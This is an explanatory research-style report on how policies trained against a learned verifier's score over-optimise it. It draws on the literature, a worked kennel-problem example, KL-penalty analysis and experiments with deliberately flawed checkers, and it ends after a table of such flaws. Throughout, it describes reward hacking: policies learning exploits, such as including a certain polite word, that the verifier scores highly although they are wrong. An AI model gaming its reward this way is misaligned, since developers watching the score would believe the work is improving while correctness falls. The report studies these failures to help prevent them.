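# Over-optimisation of a learned verifier's score, and iterative training of verifier and policy

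## What is a learned verifier, and why train a policy on its score?

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model, usually a language model, trained to estimate how likely a solution to a problem is to be correct. Developers use its score to pick the best of several solutions written by another model, called the policy, and as a reward for training the policy. Every verifier makes mistakes, so a policy trained to raise the score can learn to write wrong solutions that score well. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the share of correct solutions falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. One response is to label the new wrong solutions, retrain the verifier with them included, and then resume training the policy.

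Terminology varies between papers. In this report, the policy is the model that writes solutions (some papers call it the generator or the prover), and a rollout is one solution sampled from it. A labelled problem has a known answer, so anyone can mark a rollout correct or incorrect. A rollout's score is the number the verifier gives it.

### One problem through the loop

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic recipe for training a verifier, along with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. One example in the paper is to work out how much food a kennel of three German Shepherds and two bulldogs eats in a week, if each Shepherd eats 5 kilograms a day and each bulldog eats 3. The Shepherds need 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, which makes 21 a day and 147 a week.

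A policy gets this problem right on some attempts and wrong on others. One of the language models in the paper multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and answered 56, which did not account for there being more than one dog of each breed. A smaller model answered 49. A program can label these rollouts without any judgement by comparing the final number with the correct answer, 147.

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts for each of about 7,500 training problems, so the verifier learned from roughly 750,000 solutions, each labelled 1 or 0. The verifier takes the problem and the solution as input, but not the answer key, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training penalises the squared gap between that number and the label. Suppose the kennel problem is in the training set. The "56" solution has a label of 0, so the penalty is 0.81 if the verifier gives it a score of 0.9, and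 0.01 if the score is 0.1. Over many examples the verifier learns whatever features of a solution go along with a correct final answer, including some that have to do with arithmetic and others that may not.

Cobbe and colleagues used the score only to choose among finished solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, closed the loop and trained the policy on it. In one of their set-ups the reward is simply

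R(z | x) = V(x, z),

where x is the problem, z the solution and V the verifier's score. A policy trained this way is a score-maximising policy. The number 147 plays no part in this stage. A solution that ends in 56 and scores 0.9 earns more than a solution that ends in 147 and scores 0.7.

After training the policy this way for a while, Kirchner and colleagues completed the round by sampling new rollouts from various points in the policy's training, labelling them with a rule-based grader, mixing them into the verifier's data and training the verifier again. They split the problems into two halves so that the verifier and the policy never trained on the same problem. They started both models from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's data changed from one round to the next.

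### How a score comes under pressure

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the better-scoring solutions more probable. Suppose four solutions to the kennel problem score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so a common type of algorithm raises the probability of the first solution strongly and the second slightly, and lowers the probability of the other two. If the 0.9 went to the "56" solution, which leaves out the number of dogs, that mistake becomes more common in the next batch, and the next update has more of it to reinforce. A typical run repeats this cycle for thousands or millions of batches, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

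Best-of-n selects for a high verifier score without training the policy on it. The policy writes n solutions and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues found that, with n at 100, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned one with 175 billion that answered without a verifier. But a larger n also makes it more likely that a rare mistake is chosen. If the policy writes a certain kind of wrong solution once in a thousand attempts, and the verifier scores it above everything else, best-of-10 picks it about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63%.

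The two methods differ in how far they can travel. Best-of-n only ever selects from what the starting policy already writes. In reinforcement learning each update changes the policy that produces the next batch, so a long run can arrive at solutions the starting policy would practically never have written. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

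KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

summed over possible solutions y. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts weight on solutions that π₀ considered unlikely. For best-of-n there is an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use to compare the methods. It gives about 3.6 for n = 100 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning with nothing to hold the policy back, they found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They also warn against reading KL as a common currency, because the two methods spend it so differently.

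Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises the average of V − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting how heavily movement away from the starting policy is penalised. The optimal policy multiplies each solution's original probability by exp(V/β) and rescales. If two solutions were equally likely at the start and score 0.9 and 0.5, the first ends up about 1.5 times as likely as the second with β at 1, and about 55 times as likely with β at 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't measure correctness, so amplifying an error that the starting policy already makes fairly often adds little to the penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected true quality much as stopping training early did, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

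### Graders that are easy to confuse with it

A rule-based answer checker is an ordinary program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. Reinforcement learning with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it underlies most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). These programs seldom accept wrong answers, but they reject right ones in an unexpected format. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, for example because they failed to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Huang and colleagues therefore added a language model to recheck rejected answers, which raised the trained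 policy's average benchmark accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%. That model is still given the answer key and only decides whether two answers match, which is an easier task than that of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

A preference reward model, the standard tool of reinforcement learning from human feedback, learns from people's choices between two responses. Its training uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own. In practice, the distinction between preference reward models and learned verifiers is not sharp. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier with the pairwise method, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, so its scores rank solutions but are not probabilities. In preliminary experiments, they found that the choice of method made no difference to the overall course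 of training.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Labelling the steps by hand is slow. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a popular shortcut, which is to count a step as correct if a language model can get from there to the right answer within a fixed number of tries. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues also outputs a number after every word fragment, but each number predicts whether the final answer will be right.

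| Kind of grader | What it learns from | What it gives the "56" solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Nothing; programmers write the rules | A rejection, because 56 is not 147 |
| Learned verifier | Solutions marked correct or incorrect | An estimate that it is correct, such as 0.2 |
| Preference reward model | People's choices between two responses | A number that means something only beside another response's |
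| Process reward model | Labels on single steps | A low score at the line that forgets the number of dogs |

A learned verifier can be discriminative, outputting only a number, or generative, writing a critique and then a verdict.

### Why use a learned score when labels exist

When every training problem has an answer key and only the final answer matters, a program can compute the reward by checking answers against the key, and a learned verifier mostly adds errors. Kirchner and colleagues had keys for all their problems but still trained a policy on the verifier's score alone, as a comparison case, because developers use preference reward models this way. The keys let them measure the policy's true accuracy during this training.

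Outside such experiments, many problems have no answer key. A verifier trained on problems that have keys can score solutions to those that don't, but relying on its scores is risky because its judgement may not carry over. Kirchner and colleagues list the need for known answers as a limitation of their method, and they did not test whether its benefits extend to other subjects.

A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A solution to the kennel problem could multiply three dogs by seven days to get 21, then multiply by seven again without justification and arrive at 147. An answer checker would give it full reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often call flawed proofs valid. A learned verifier can have the same problem. If its labels come from final answers,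 solutions like the kennel one are marked correct in its training data, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. They show one case in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer, so it may learn more than its labels contain. But they picked that case by hand, so it is weak evidence. A verifier probably needs labels that assess the reasoning itself to judge reasoning reliably.

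Such labels are the only option for proofs, which have no final answer to match. Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests and had experts grade a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a generative verifier on the grades, trained a policy on the verifier's score, and then retrained the verifier on the harder proofs that the improved policy wrote. Using a lot of computation at test time, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts checked the proofs, so the result does not depend on the verifier's own grading. It is strong evidence that training on a learned score can work, at least when developers keep the verifier up to date. Essays and medical advice also have no final answer to match, and they are harder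 to label because experts may not agree on the grades.

Another reason to train a policy on a verifier's score is to keep its solutions readable. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a policy only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became largely unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling right from wrong. A small verifier's score let them reward solutions that are easy to check.

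### Goodhart's law and the two problems it creates

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A verifier's score is a measure of correctness, and training a policy on it makes it a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats over-optimisation as the extreme form of the law, in which raising the measure lowers the true quality.

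A policy trained on a learned verifier's score drifts towards exploits, which are incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly and that the policy can learn to produce. An exploit and a good solution with the same score receive the same reward, so training favours whichever is easier to reach. Selecting solutions by their score can be enough to show the effect, even without training the policy on it. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under best-of-n began to fall once n passed about 400.

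The verifier's training data also go out of date. Those 750,000 labelled solutions came from one policy at one time. On that policy's rollouts, a score of 0.8 may well mean that a solution has an 80% chance of being right, but this may not hold once the policy writes differently. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without answer keys, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weaker generator but only 17% from a stronger one. Retraining the verifier on newly labelled rollouts can bring it up to date, but the policy then trains against a new verifier that has its own errors.

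## Why can a rising verifier score go with falling correctness?

Training can raise a verifier's average score by making the policy write more correct solutions or more of the incorrect solutions that the verifier overrates. Early in training, most of the gain usually comes from correct solutions, because the verifier was trained on rollouts much like the ones it is now scoring. Later, when few poor solutions remain, more and more of the gain comes from the verifier's mistakes. Over-optimisation begins when accuracy, the share of rollouts that are correct, starts to fall.

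### A worked example

Suppose that a policy's rollouts on one problem come in three kinds:

- Good rollouts make up 60% of the total. They score 0.9, and 90% of them are correct.
- Poor rollouts make up 39.9%. They score 0.1, and 10% of them are correct.
- Exploits make up 0.1%. They score 0.99, and none of them is correct.

This verifier is excellent by most standards. Its scores match the true frequencies for all but one rollout in a thousand, and their correlation with correctness is about 0.79.

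Now multiply the probability of each rollout by exp(k × score) and rescale. As before, this gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with k = 1/β, so a larger k means harder optimisation. At k = 0 the policy is unchanged, and its accuracy is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.399 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.58.

At k = 10 the weights before rescaling are

- good: 0.6 × exp(9) = 4,862
- poor: 0.399 × exp(1) = 1.08
- exploits: 0.001 × exp(9.9) = 19.9

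The three numbers add up to 4,883, which gives shares of 99.6%, 0.02% and 0.4%. Accuracy rises to 89.6%, and almost all of the improvement comes from removing poor rollouts.

From here on, only the ratio of exploits to good rollouts matters. It starts at 1 to 600 and grows by a factor of exp(0.09k), because an exploit scores 0.09 more than a good rollout. At k = 50 that factor is 90, which makes the ratio about 1 to 7. At k = 100 the factor is 8,103, and exploits outnumber good rollouts by more than 13 to 1.

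| k | Good | Poor | Exploits | Accuracy | Mean score | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 58% | 0.581 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 90% | 0.900 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 78% | 0.912 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 6% | 0.984 | 6.2 |

Accuracy peaks near k = 9 and falls back to its starting value of 58% at about k = 64. Over the same range, the mean score rises from 0.58 to 0.93, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

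A general rule explains the table. As k grows, the mean score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the scores among the current policy's rollouts, which is never negative. Accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and correctness among those rollouts, so it rises only while the higher-scoring rollouts are more often correct than the lower-scoring ones. This is true at the start, when nearly all of the variation in score is between good and poor rollouts. Once the poor ones have gone, the only variation left is between good rollouts and exploits. The exploits score higher but are wrong, so accuracy falls.

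In practice, reinforcement learning only approximates this reweighting. It can lead the policy to produce outputs that the starting policy doesn't, so an exploit can become common later even if it is absent from the first thousand rollouts.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is a broader term than over-optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use it for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Here the proxy is the verifier's score and the true reward is correctness. Their formal definition concerns what could happen. Write J₁(π) for a policy's average score and J₂(π) for its accuracy. The two rewards are hackable if there are any two policies π and π′ with

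J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A verifier's score is hackable if some change of policy would raise the score and lower accuracy. If no such change exists, the score is unhackable, and no amount of optimising it can lower accuracy.

Unhackability is a very demanding standard, and even a verifier that ranks solutions perfectly can fail it. In the kennel problem, suppose the verifier gives the correct answer, 147, a score of 0.9, and gives the wrong answers 49 and 56 scores of 0.5 and 0.1. A policy that writes 147 half the time and 56 half the time has a mean score of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50%. A policy that writes 147 on 40% of attempts and 49 on the rest has a mean score of 0.66 and an accuracy of 40%. The second policy scores higher but is right less often, so the verifier is hackable.

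Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. They call two rewards unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For a single problem, this means the verifier must give every correct solution the same score and every incorrect solution the same lower score. The theorem holds even among policies that already score well.

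Reward hacking is easier to rule out when the policy must pick from a finite list. In one example, a robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and each of three rooms is worth 1 to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms has a higher reward and a lower value than another. If it counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner, so the reward is hackable. Language models sample their solutions at random, so the stricter result applies to them.

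On this basis, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers can't safely optimise them without limits. But they also stress that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking, and the kennel example shows why. If a verifier ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one, reweighting by exp(k × score) does not lower accuracy at any k, even though some other change of policy would raise the score and lower accuracy.

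*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In one of the paper's examples, average traffic speed is a good proxy for commuting time under typical human driving. A policy hacks this proxy if it raises average speed but does worse than human drivers on the true objective. By this definition, reward hacking in the worked example begins at about k = 64, when accuracy drops below 58%. Over-optimisation begins much earlier, near k = 9, and between these two points the policy is getting worse but is still better than when training began.

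### What breaks the link between score and correctness

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that can make a measure fail when it is optimised. These mechanisms often occur together but have different consequences.

The simplest is selection on noise, which they call regressional Goodhart. If the score is true quality plus random error, the top-scoring solutions will tend to be both good and lucky. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect when both parts are independent and follow normal distributions. Of every extra point of score, the fraction that is real quality is

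Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality varies four times as much as error, that fraction is 0.8. The policy keeps improving, but by less than its score does. Similarly, the wrong solutions among the good rollouts in the worked example limit accuracy to at most 90%, but they don't make it fall.

Noise can explain over-optimisation only if huge errors are unusually common. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed error produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than outstanding solutions, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

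A second mechanism, extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where the relationship between score and correctness held. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares selection on noise to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the model of the relationship was too simple, and the terms it left out were small in the training data but become large elsewhere. In the other, the relationship itself changes past some point. For example, an instrument gives readings that are too low when the wind is stronger than it can withstand.

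Exploits like those in the worked example are hard for a verifier to learn about because they rarely appear in its training data. If it trains on 100 rollouts for the problem, there is a 90% chance that none of them is an exploit, in which case it extrapolates its score of 0.99 from other solutions. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy will eventually write answers far longer than anyone wants. They expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline in their experiments, but they did not run a test that isolates it.

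Length can also mislead through causal Goodhart, in which a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may be good and also happen to be long. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers without improving them. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like selection on noise when it appears in their data.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, where the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A score-maximising policy is in a similar position to the breeders, though it doesn't have to understand the verifier or intend to deceive it. Reinforcing whatever scores well is in effect a search for the verifier's errors, and it has found many in actual training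 runs. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Cobbe and colleagues provide the clearest early evidence from a verifier of correctness. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy fell when they chose among more than 400 solutions per problem, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. They attributed the decline to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The worked example shows the same pattern. Accuracy falls from 89% with best-of-7 to 81% with best-of-100 and 33% with best-of-1,000, because a sample of 1,000 usually contains an exploit.

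Cobbe and colleagues also tried letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions, it was best to let the top 3 to 5 vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. This makes sense if the very top of a long ranking contains a few exploits, which the other solutions can outvote. They found that a small verifier worked well with a large policy, and suggested that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to tell solutions apart. Such heuristics would make exploits easy to find. Still, the decline past 400 solutions was measured with one size of verifier on one set of problems, and the policy was not training on the score.

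A year later Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve, for preference reward models. Human labels were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

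- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a governs the early gains and b the eventual decline. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/2b, and all of the gain has gone by twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

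Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curves are averages, and scores on single questions are much more erratic. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best-of-10 answer was "A sponge". The best-of-100 answer was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. At n = 30,000, the chosen answer was about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge answer's.

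Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their policies' gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and showed a similar gap between proxy and gold scores, so its greater capability did not seem to make it find the proxy's errors sooner. This comparison covered only two policy sizes, both small by today's standards, so it is weak evidence about current models.

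Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model. If developers cover the same total distance, d, in m rounds with a fresh reward model each time, the final gold score should be b·d·log m higher than with a single round. The early-gains term, a, does not change, so on this account retraining reduces the decline but not the loss from ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

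The data side of this picture was unclear until September 2026, when *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed a law that includes it. If M is the number of comparisons used for training, K is the KL divergence allowed, and σ is the spread of true quality, then the gain in true reward can be no more than roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)),

leaving aside a constant for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. When K is the smaller quantity, the gain grows with √K, as in the early part of the 2022 curves. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't bring any further gain, because the data do not contain enough information about which responses are best. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

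The experiments behind it used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score each proxy could reach rose in line with √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well. Either way, the returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

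The formula gives an upper bound on the gain, so it shows when progress must stop but not how steeply quality falls afterwards. The experiments covered only best-of-n and exponential reweighting of sampled responses, not policy training, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* lists as future work. Both this paper and the 2022 one studied preferences, so the general shape of their curves should carry over to verifiers of correctness, but not the constants.

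### When a KL penalty fails

In the worked example, a KL penalty works well if it is strong enough. The optimal policy is 90% accurate with β at 0.1 and 6% accurate with β at 0.01.

The rarer the exploits are in the starting policy, the stronger the optimisation must be before they overtake good rollouts, but the effect of rarity is modest. Exploits overtake good rollouts at k = 71. If the starting policy wrote them ten times less often, the crossover would be at k = 97, and if it wrote them ten times more often, at k = 45. Each tenfold change in frequency shifts the crossover by about 26 because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probabilities. Halving the exploits' score advantage from 0.09 to 0.045 would double the crossover to k = 142.

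Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that some policies then have arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true quality than the starting policy.

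The proof constructs a policy that usually behaves normally but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs gains at least about 1 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in a million outputs, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00003. This construction doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t is exp(−t), the KL divergence is about 1 in both cases.

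Kwa and colleagues note that this failure can't happen with a bounded reward, such as a verifier score that is a probability. When score and accuracy both lie between 0 and 1, neither average can move by more than √(KL/2), so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 can have lost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. This limit is too loose to be useful for long training runs. At k = 100 in the worked example, the divergence is 6.2, which puts the limit above 1, and accuracy has collapsed even though the score never exceeds 0.99. The guarantee also doesn't apply if developers train the verifier on pairs of solutions or use its log-odds as the reward, because the reward is then unbounded.

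Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Producing the best text they found in just 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find text that is overrated by more, but heavy tails do not seem to be the usual cause of over-optimisation.

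Kwa and colleagues prove that when error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. This is because exp(k × (quality + error)) splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so the reweighting favours quality just as it would if there were no error. They think the 2022 experiments still showed a decline because real reward models probably violate the independence assumption. In one of their examples, the verifier makes no errors on very good or very bad outputs but large random ones on middling outputs. However high the threshold, almost every output that scores above it is then a middling one that the verifier happened to overrate, so quality stops improving. The exploits in the worked example violate independence more severely, since the largest overestimates all belong to wrong solutions. *The Strong, Weak and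 Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption, so its version of the theory fits learned verifiers better.

### A geometric account and a stopping rule

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turning point with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid. It must then follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

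The possible policies in the worked example form a triangle, whose corners are policies that write only good rollouts, only poor rollouts and only exploits. The directions of increasing score and increasing accuracy are about 71° apart. Moving straight in the score direction replaces poor rollouts with both good ones and exploits, until the path reaches the edge of the triangle at 77% good rollouts and 23% exploits. By then accuracy has risen from 58% to 69%. The path then follows the edge to the exploit corner, where the score is 0.99 and accuracy is zero. Exponential reweighting takes a curved path, and accuracy reaches 90% before that path turns towards the exploit corner, because reweighting multiplies the existing shares and exploits start with a very small one.

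Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids, random networks of states and trees, to find out how common such turning points are. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They made their proxies by blending two randomly chosen rewards, and language models' verifiers have very different errors, so the figure is not an estimate for language models. But the experiments do show that the pattern can occur without a neural network or a learned reward.

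The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. The developer chooses an angle θ that is at least as large as the true angle between proxy and true reward, and stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

In the triangle, the left-hand side is 0.69 on the way to the edge and 0.06 along it. For θ = 71°, the threshold is 0.66, so training stops at the edge, where accuracy is 69%. Until then, no true reward within angle θ of the proxy can have fallen.

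In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it often stopped while the true reward was still rising, because it guards against the worst reward within the angle, which is usually not the true one. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The rule also depends on a good value for θ. A developer who believed the angle in the triangle was under 5° would continue along the edge to the exploit corner. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate check of the true reward. For a verifier, the labelled problems provide such a check. But the estimate can only account for solutions the policy has already written. A sample of 100 rollouts from the worked example would most likely contain no exploits, so the angle would seem close to zero.

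## Which verifier errors do policies learn to exploit?

Policies learn to exploit errors that they can reproduce. If a verifier accepts wrong solutions because of a shared feature, such as a phrase or a format, training can make that feature more common. Errors that occur at random mostly slow training down, because they give the policy no feature to learn. The verifier's overall error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm its errors will cause.

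Most of the experiments below use a verifier that outputs only 1 for accept or 0 for reject. In many of them, the researchers deliberately added errors to an accurate checker, so they knew the policy's true accuracy throughout.

### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction f of incorrect solutions (its false-positive rate) and rejects a fraction m of correct ones (its false-negative rate), and that these errors have nothing to do with what the solutions contain. A correct solution then earns 1 − m on average and an incorrect one earns f. The difference between them is

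J = 1 − f − m,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss.

Training compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If a share p of the policy's solutions is correct, the average reward is f + Jp. On average, then,

- a correct solution earns J(1 − p) more than the average
- an incorrect solution earns Jp less than the average.

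With a perfect verifier these gaps would be 1 − p and p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. For example, if a policy is right 40% of the time and the verifier has f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, then J is 0.7. Correct solutions earn 0.42 above the average instead of 0.6, and incorrect ones earn 0.28 below it instead of 0.4. The signal is weaker but still favours correct solutions. This is a special case of the covariance rule behind the worked example, because the covariance between a 0-or-1 reward and correctness is p(1 − p)J.

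Many training algorithms also divide the gaps by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. For that case Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for w, the share of solutions that are wrong:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong solutions die out. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. When J is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones, and they take over. As long as the policy sometimes writes a correct solution to begin with, errors that leave J above zero change how fast it learns and not where it ends up. False negatives have an additional cost late in training. With them, doubling the length of training eventually halves the remaining share of wrong solutions, whereas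 without them it cuts that share to a quarter.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. However, real runs end before they reach the theory's limit. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. They also note that a KL penalty makes training settle at a point that depends on J, so training for longer may not close the gap.

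Several experiments have found that policies tolerate a lot of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, with unit tests as the verifier. They inverted every test result in a randomly chosen fraction q of batches. Inverting a batch reverses its training signal, so the average signal is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the clean one, which is J when both error rates equal q. At every tested rate up to 20%, the model's average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of its score after clean training. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. There were only 90 held-out problems, so the uncertainty is larger than some of these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

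How errors cluster also matters. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of individual solutions, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they inverted whole batches and 0.900 with clean training. Inverting single solutions scrambles the ranking within a batch, which may explain the lower score, but they ran the single-solution version only twice.

J does not fully predict whether training will succeed, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% without the inversions. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were inverted, although J was 0.4.

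### Errors the policy can trigger

The derivation of J assumes that f and m stay fixed while the policy changes, but the policy can change the verifier's error rate by changing what it writes. For example, if the verifier accepts any solution containing a certain phrase, f is small when few solutions contain the phrase and close to 1 when nearly all do.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They took a program that checks the final answer, added one flaw at a time, and trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. They then tested each model on 500 new sums.

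| Flaw added to the checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
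| Accepts any solution naming a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

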